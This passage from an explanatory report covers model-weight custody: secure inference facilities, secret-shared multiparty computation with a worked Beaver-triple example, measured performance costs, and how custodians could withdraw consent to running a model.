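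### Securing the building

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting the whole site where a model runs, using purpose-built facilities that meet SL5. These facilities would divide the system into strictly isolated parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would leave out every unnecessary feature and use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components meet their specifications.

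A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, can carry questions into the facility without letting weights out. But the answers also need a way out, and a compromised system could hide pieces of the weights in them. The facility therefore also has to limit the amount and form of the output.

RAND thinks such facilities could be built today with proven technology. The SL5 draft, which has a target of 2028 or 2029 and describes gaps in current chips, is less optimistic. The difference is smaller than it looks because RAND accepts severe restrictions on outside connections, software changes and physical access. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

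Fixed software would suit a quorum of custodians, since they could examine one program thoroughly and would rarely have to approve another. But the facility does not divide control, so once the weights are inside, the custodians depend on the organisation that runs the building. They could ask for a role in running it, such as having an auditor's employee present whenever anyone opens a cabinet, but this would again be an approval rule that people enforce.

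### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Secure multiparty computation lets the custodians run the model without ever making the weights readable. The custodians' servers keep their shares of the weights, receive shares of the user's question and calculate shares of the answer. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so the main problem is how to add and multiply using shares.

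Suppose two servers each hold one share of the weight 7 and one share of the input 9, where the two shares of a number add up to it modulo 101. The weight is split into 40 and 68, and the input into 30 and 80. To add the weight and the input, each server adds its two shares. The results, 70 and 148, add up to 218, which is 16 modulo 101.

Multiplication by a public number is just as easy. If the weight 7 were public, the servers would calculate 7·30 and 7·80, which are 8 and 55 modulo 101, and these add up to the correct product, 63. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system that uses public weights so that its servers can do all the matrix multiplications without communicating.

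If the weight is secret too, the product is (40 + 68)·(30 + 80). Expanding this gives two terms that combine one server's share of the weight with the other's share of the input, and neither server can calculate these alone. Beaver's 1991 solution uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all prepared in advance. Here a = 12 and b = 20, so c = 240, or 38 modulo 101. Each server holds only a share of each number, so neither knows a, b or c.

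| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 40 | 68 | 7 |
| Input x | 30 | 80 | 9 |
| a | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| b | 50 | 71 | 20 |
| c = a·b | 90 | 49 | 38 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. They exchange the results and add them up, which gives w − a = −5 and x − b = −11. These differences reveal nothing about w and x, because a and b are random.
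2. The product w·x equals c − 5·b − 11·a + 55, since w is a − 5 and x is b − 11.
3. Server 1 calculates 90 − 5·50 − 11·5 + 55 = −160, which is 42 modulo 101.
4. Server 2 calculates 49 − 5·71 − 11·7 = −383, which is 21 modulo 101. Only one server adds the 55.

The new shares, 42 and 21, add up to 63. Neither server has learned the weight, the input or the product, but they had to exchange messages once. They can multiply matrices the same way, with random matrices in place of a and b.

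A trillion secret weights would require a trillion masks like a. With 64-bit numbers, each server would have to send 8 terabytes of masked weights to the other. The servers need to send them only once if they keep the same mask for each weight, but every new input requires a new b and a new c. Preparing c takes about as much multiplication as the model's own matrix products.

Someone also has to prepare these numbers. A dealer who prepares them knows that a = 12, and if it overheard the difference −5, it could work out that the weight is 7. The servers can prepare the numbers together instead, but this takes more work. If they use a dealer, it has to be independent of both servers and unable to see their messages, which makes it another organisation that the custodians must trust.

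The other difficulty is the nonlinear steps between the matrix multiplications. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The servers have to compute a secret value, 0 if the number is negative and 1 if it isn't, and then multiply the number by it. Functions that involve exponentials or division take more work.

### Measured costs for language models

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up these nonlinear steps by converting them all into the same two standard operations. Its two-server system was 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of its kind and needed 20 to 24 percent less prepared key material. The servers must not collude, and the security proof assumes that they follow the protocol. Other recent work shows that performance also depends heavily on software and networks. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports tests of CrypTen, a software library for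 computing on shares, and *SecP-Tuning* (2025) describes how to adapt a language model to a task while its data stay in shares.

| Work | Task | Parties and network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | BERT-large (about 340 million weights) reading 128 tokens | Two servers | About 3 seconds, 2.4 GB of messages and 37 GB of one-time keys |
| *Federated Inference* | Small neural networks | One laptop, no network | 50 to 200 times as long as normal |
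| *SecP-Tuning* | One step of adapting a language model | Two parties, 100 megabits a second, 80 ms delay | 211 seconds |

BERT-large reads a whole text at once, but a chatbot has to run the model again for each new token it writes, so dividing the 3 seconds by 128 does not give a chatbot's time per token. Even for this small model, 1,000 texts would use up 37 terabytes of keys. Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public by default, so these figures do not include the overhead of hiding them.

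*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists two systems from 2023 that ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. PUMA took 200 seconds per token and BumbleBee took 832. The paper's own method takes 1.61 seconds per token, but that figure is for a fine-tuned model with small added matrices and a batch of 1,000 tokens, and the method uses homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers. The result therefore does not show that custodians could run a model from shares at that speed.

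An unprotected model of similar size produces about 40 tokens a second on one graphics chip, so PUMA was roughly 8,000 times slower. Forough and colleagues put the general overhead of such cryptographic methods at 100 to 10,000 times. Methods have improved since 2023, but even a system 100 times faster than PUMA would need 2 seconds per token for a model far smaller than frontier models.

Running a model on shares takes longer when the custodians' servers are far apart. *Beyond Latency* (2026) compares networks with a round-trip delay of 70 milliseconds, typical of servers far apart, and 0.02 milliseconds, typical of servers in the same building. If producing one token took 1,000 round trips, one after another, the servers would spend 70 seconds waiting on the slower network and 0.02 seconds on the faster one. The custodians could save time by putting their servers in one building, but a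 thief or a government could then reach all of them in one place.

Checking several tokens together can reduce the waiting. In *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), a small public model proposes the next few tokens and the protected model checks them all in one pass. This saves time because secure computation takes about as long for several tokens as for one. With models including Vicuna-7B, the method was 2.1 to 6 times as fast as standard secure decoding. It would not close a gap of several thousand times, but it could be combined with faster protocols.

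The number of custodians is a smaller obstacle. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) applies packed sharing, the ramp scheme described earlier, to neural networks and reports tests with 11 to 63 parties. Packing lets the parties process several values with one set of shares.

Some faster systems use the name "multiparty computation" for a simpler arrangement. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) divided Llama 3.1 8B by layers. The model's owner kept the first and last layers, and two groups of servers each held about 41 percent of the weights. Speed fell from about 40 tokens a second to about one, which is still far faster than PUMA. This is not secret sharing, because each server could read its own layers. A thief who collected the layers from both groups would have most of the model, unless the servers kept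 changing those layers as in Unextractable Protocol Models.

### Withdrawing consent

Custodians who agree to release a key may later change their minds, for example because a safety test finds a dangerous ability or the host changes owners. Whether they can still do anything depends on how the model is running.

| How the model runs | Who can read the weights | Main cost | Can custodians withdraw consent? |
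|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | The host's operator | None | No |
| Enclave, with a quorum releasing the key | Nobody, if the hardware and program are sound | Reviewing software and answering every restart; far slower without a protected graphics chip | At the next restart, or when a time limit expires |
| Secure facility | Possibly the facility's operator | A new building and fixed software | Only if the operator cooperates |
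| Multiparty computation | Nobody, unless enough servers collude | Roughly 100 to 10,000 times slower | At any time |

Help Net Security reports that the Weight Custody Manifest allows a developer to withdraw access if conditions change. Refusing the next request for a key is straightforward, but stopping a program that already has the key is harder because the program has to shut itself down. The custodians could approve only a program that erases the key and the weights after 24 hours unless a quorum renews its permission. The enclave would also need a reliable clock, since an operator who could stop the clock could keep the model running.

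Such a time limit would make the custodians' availability critical. At the response rates assumed earlier, the custodians in the running example would fail to assemble a quorum within an hour 13 percent of the time. If the program requested renewal only an hour before the deadline, the model would stop about one day in eight. Requesting it 12 hours ahead would let the auditors answer during office hours. If the hardware had failed and someone had already copied the weights, the time limit would not affect the copy.

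With multiparty computation, the model runs only while every custodian consents, and any of them can stop it immediately. If one of the two servers in the example stopped responding, the other would hold only random numbers and could not produce another token. For now, the computational overhead limits this method to small models or to occasional questions for which a very long wait is acceptable. For a frontier model in daily use, releasing the weights to protected graphics chips is more realistic, and the custodians would do well to register the chips and set a time limit before they send their first share.
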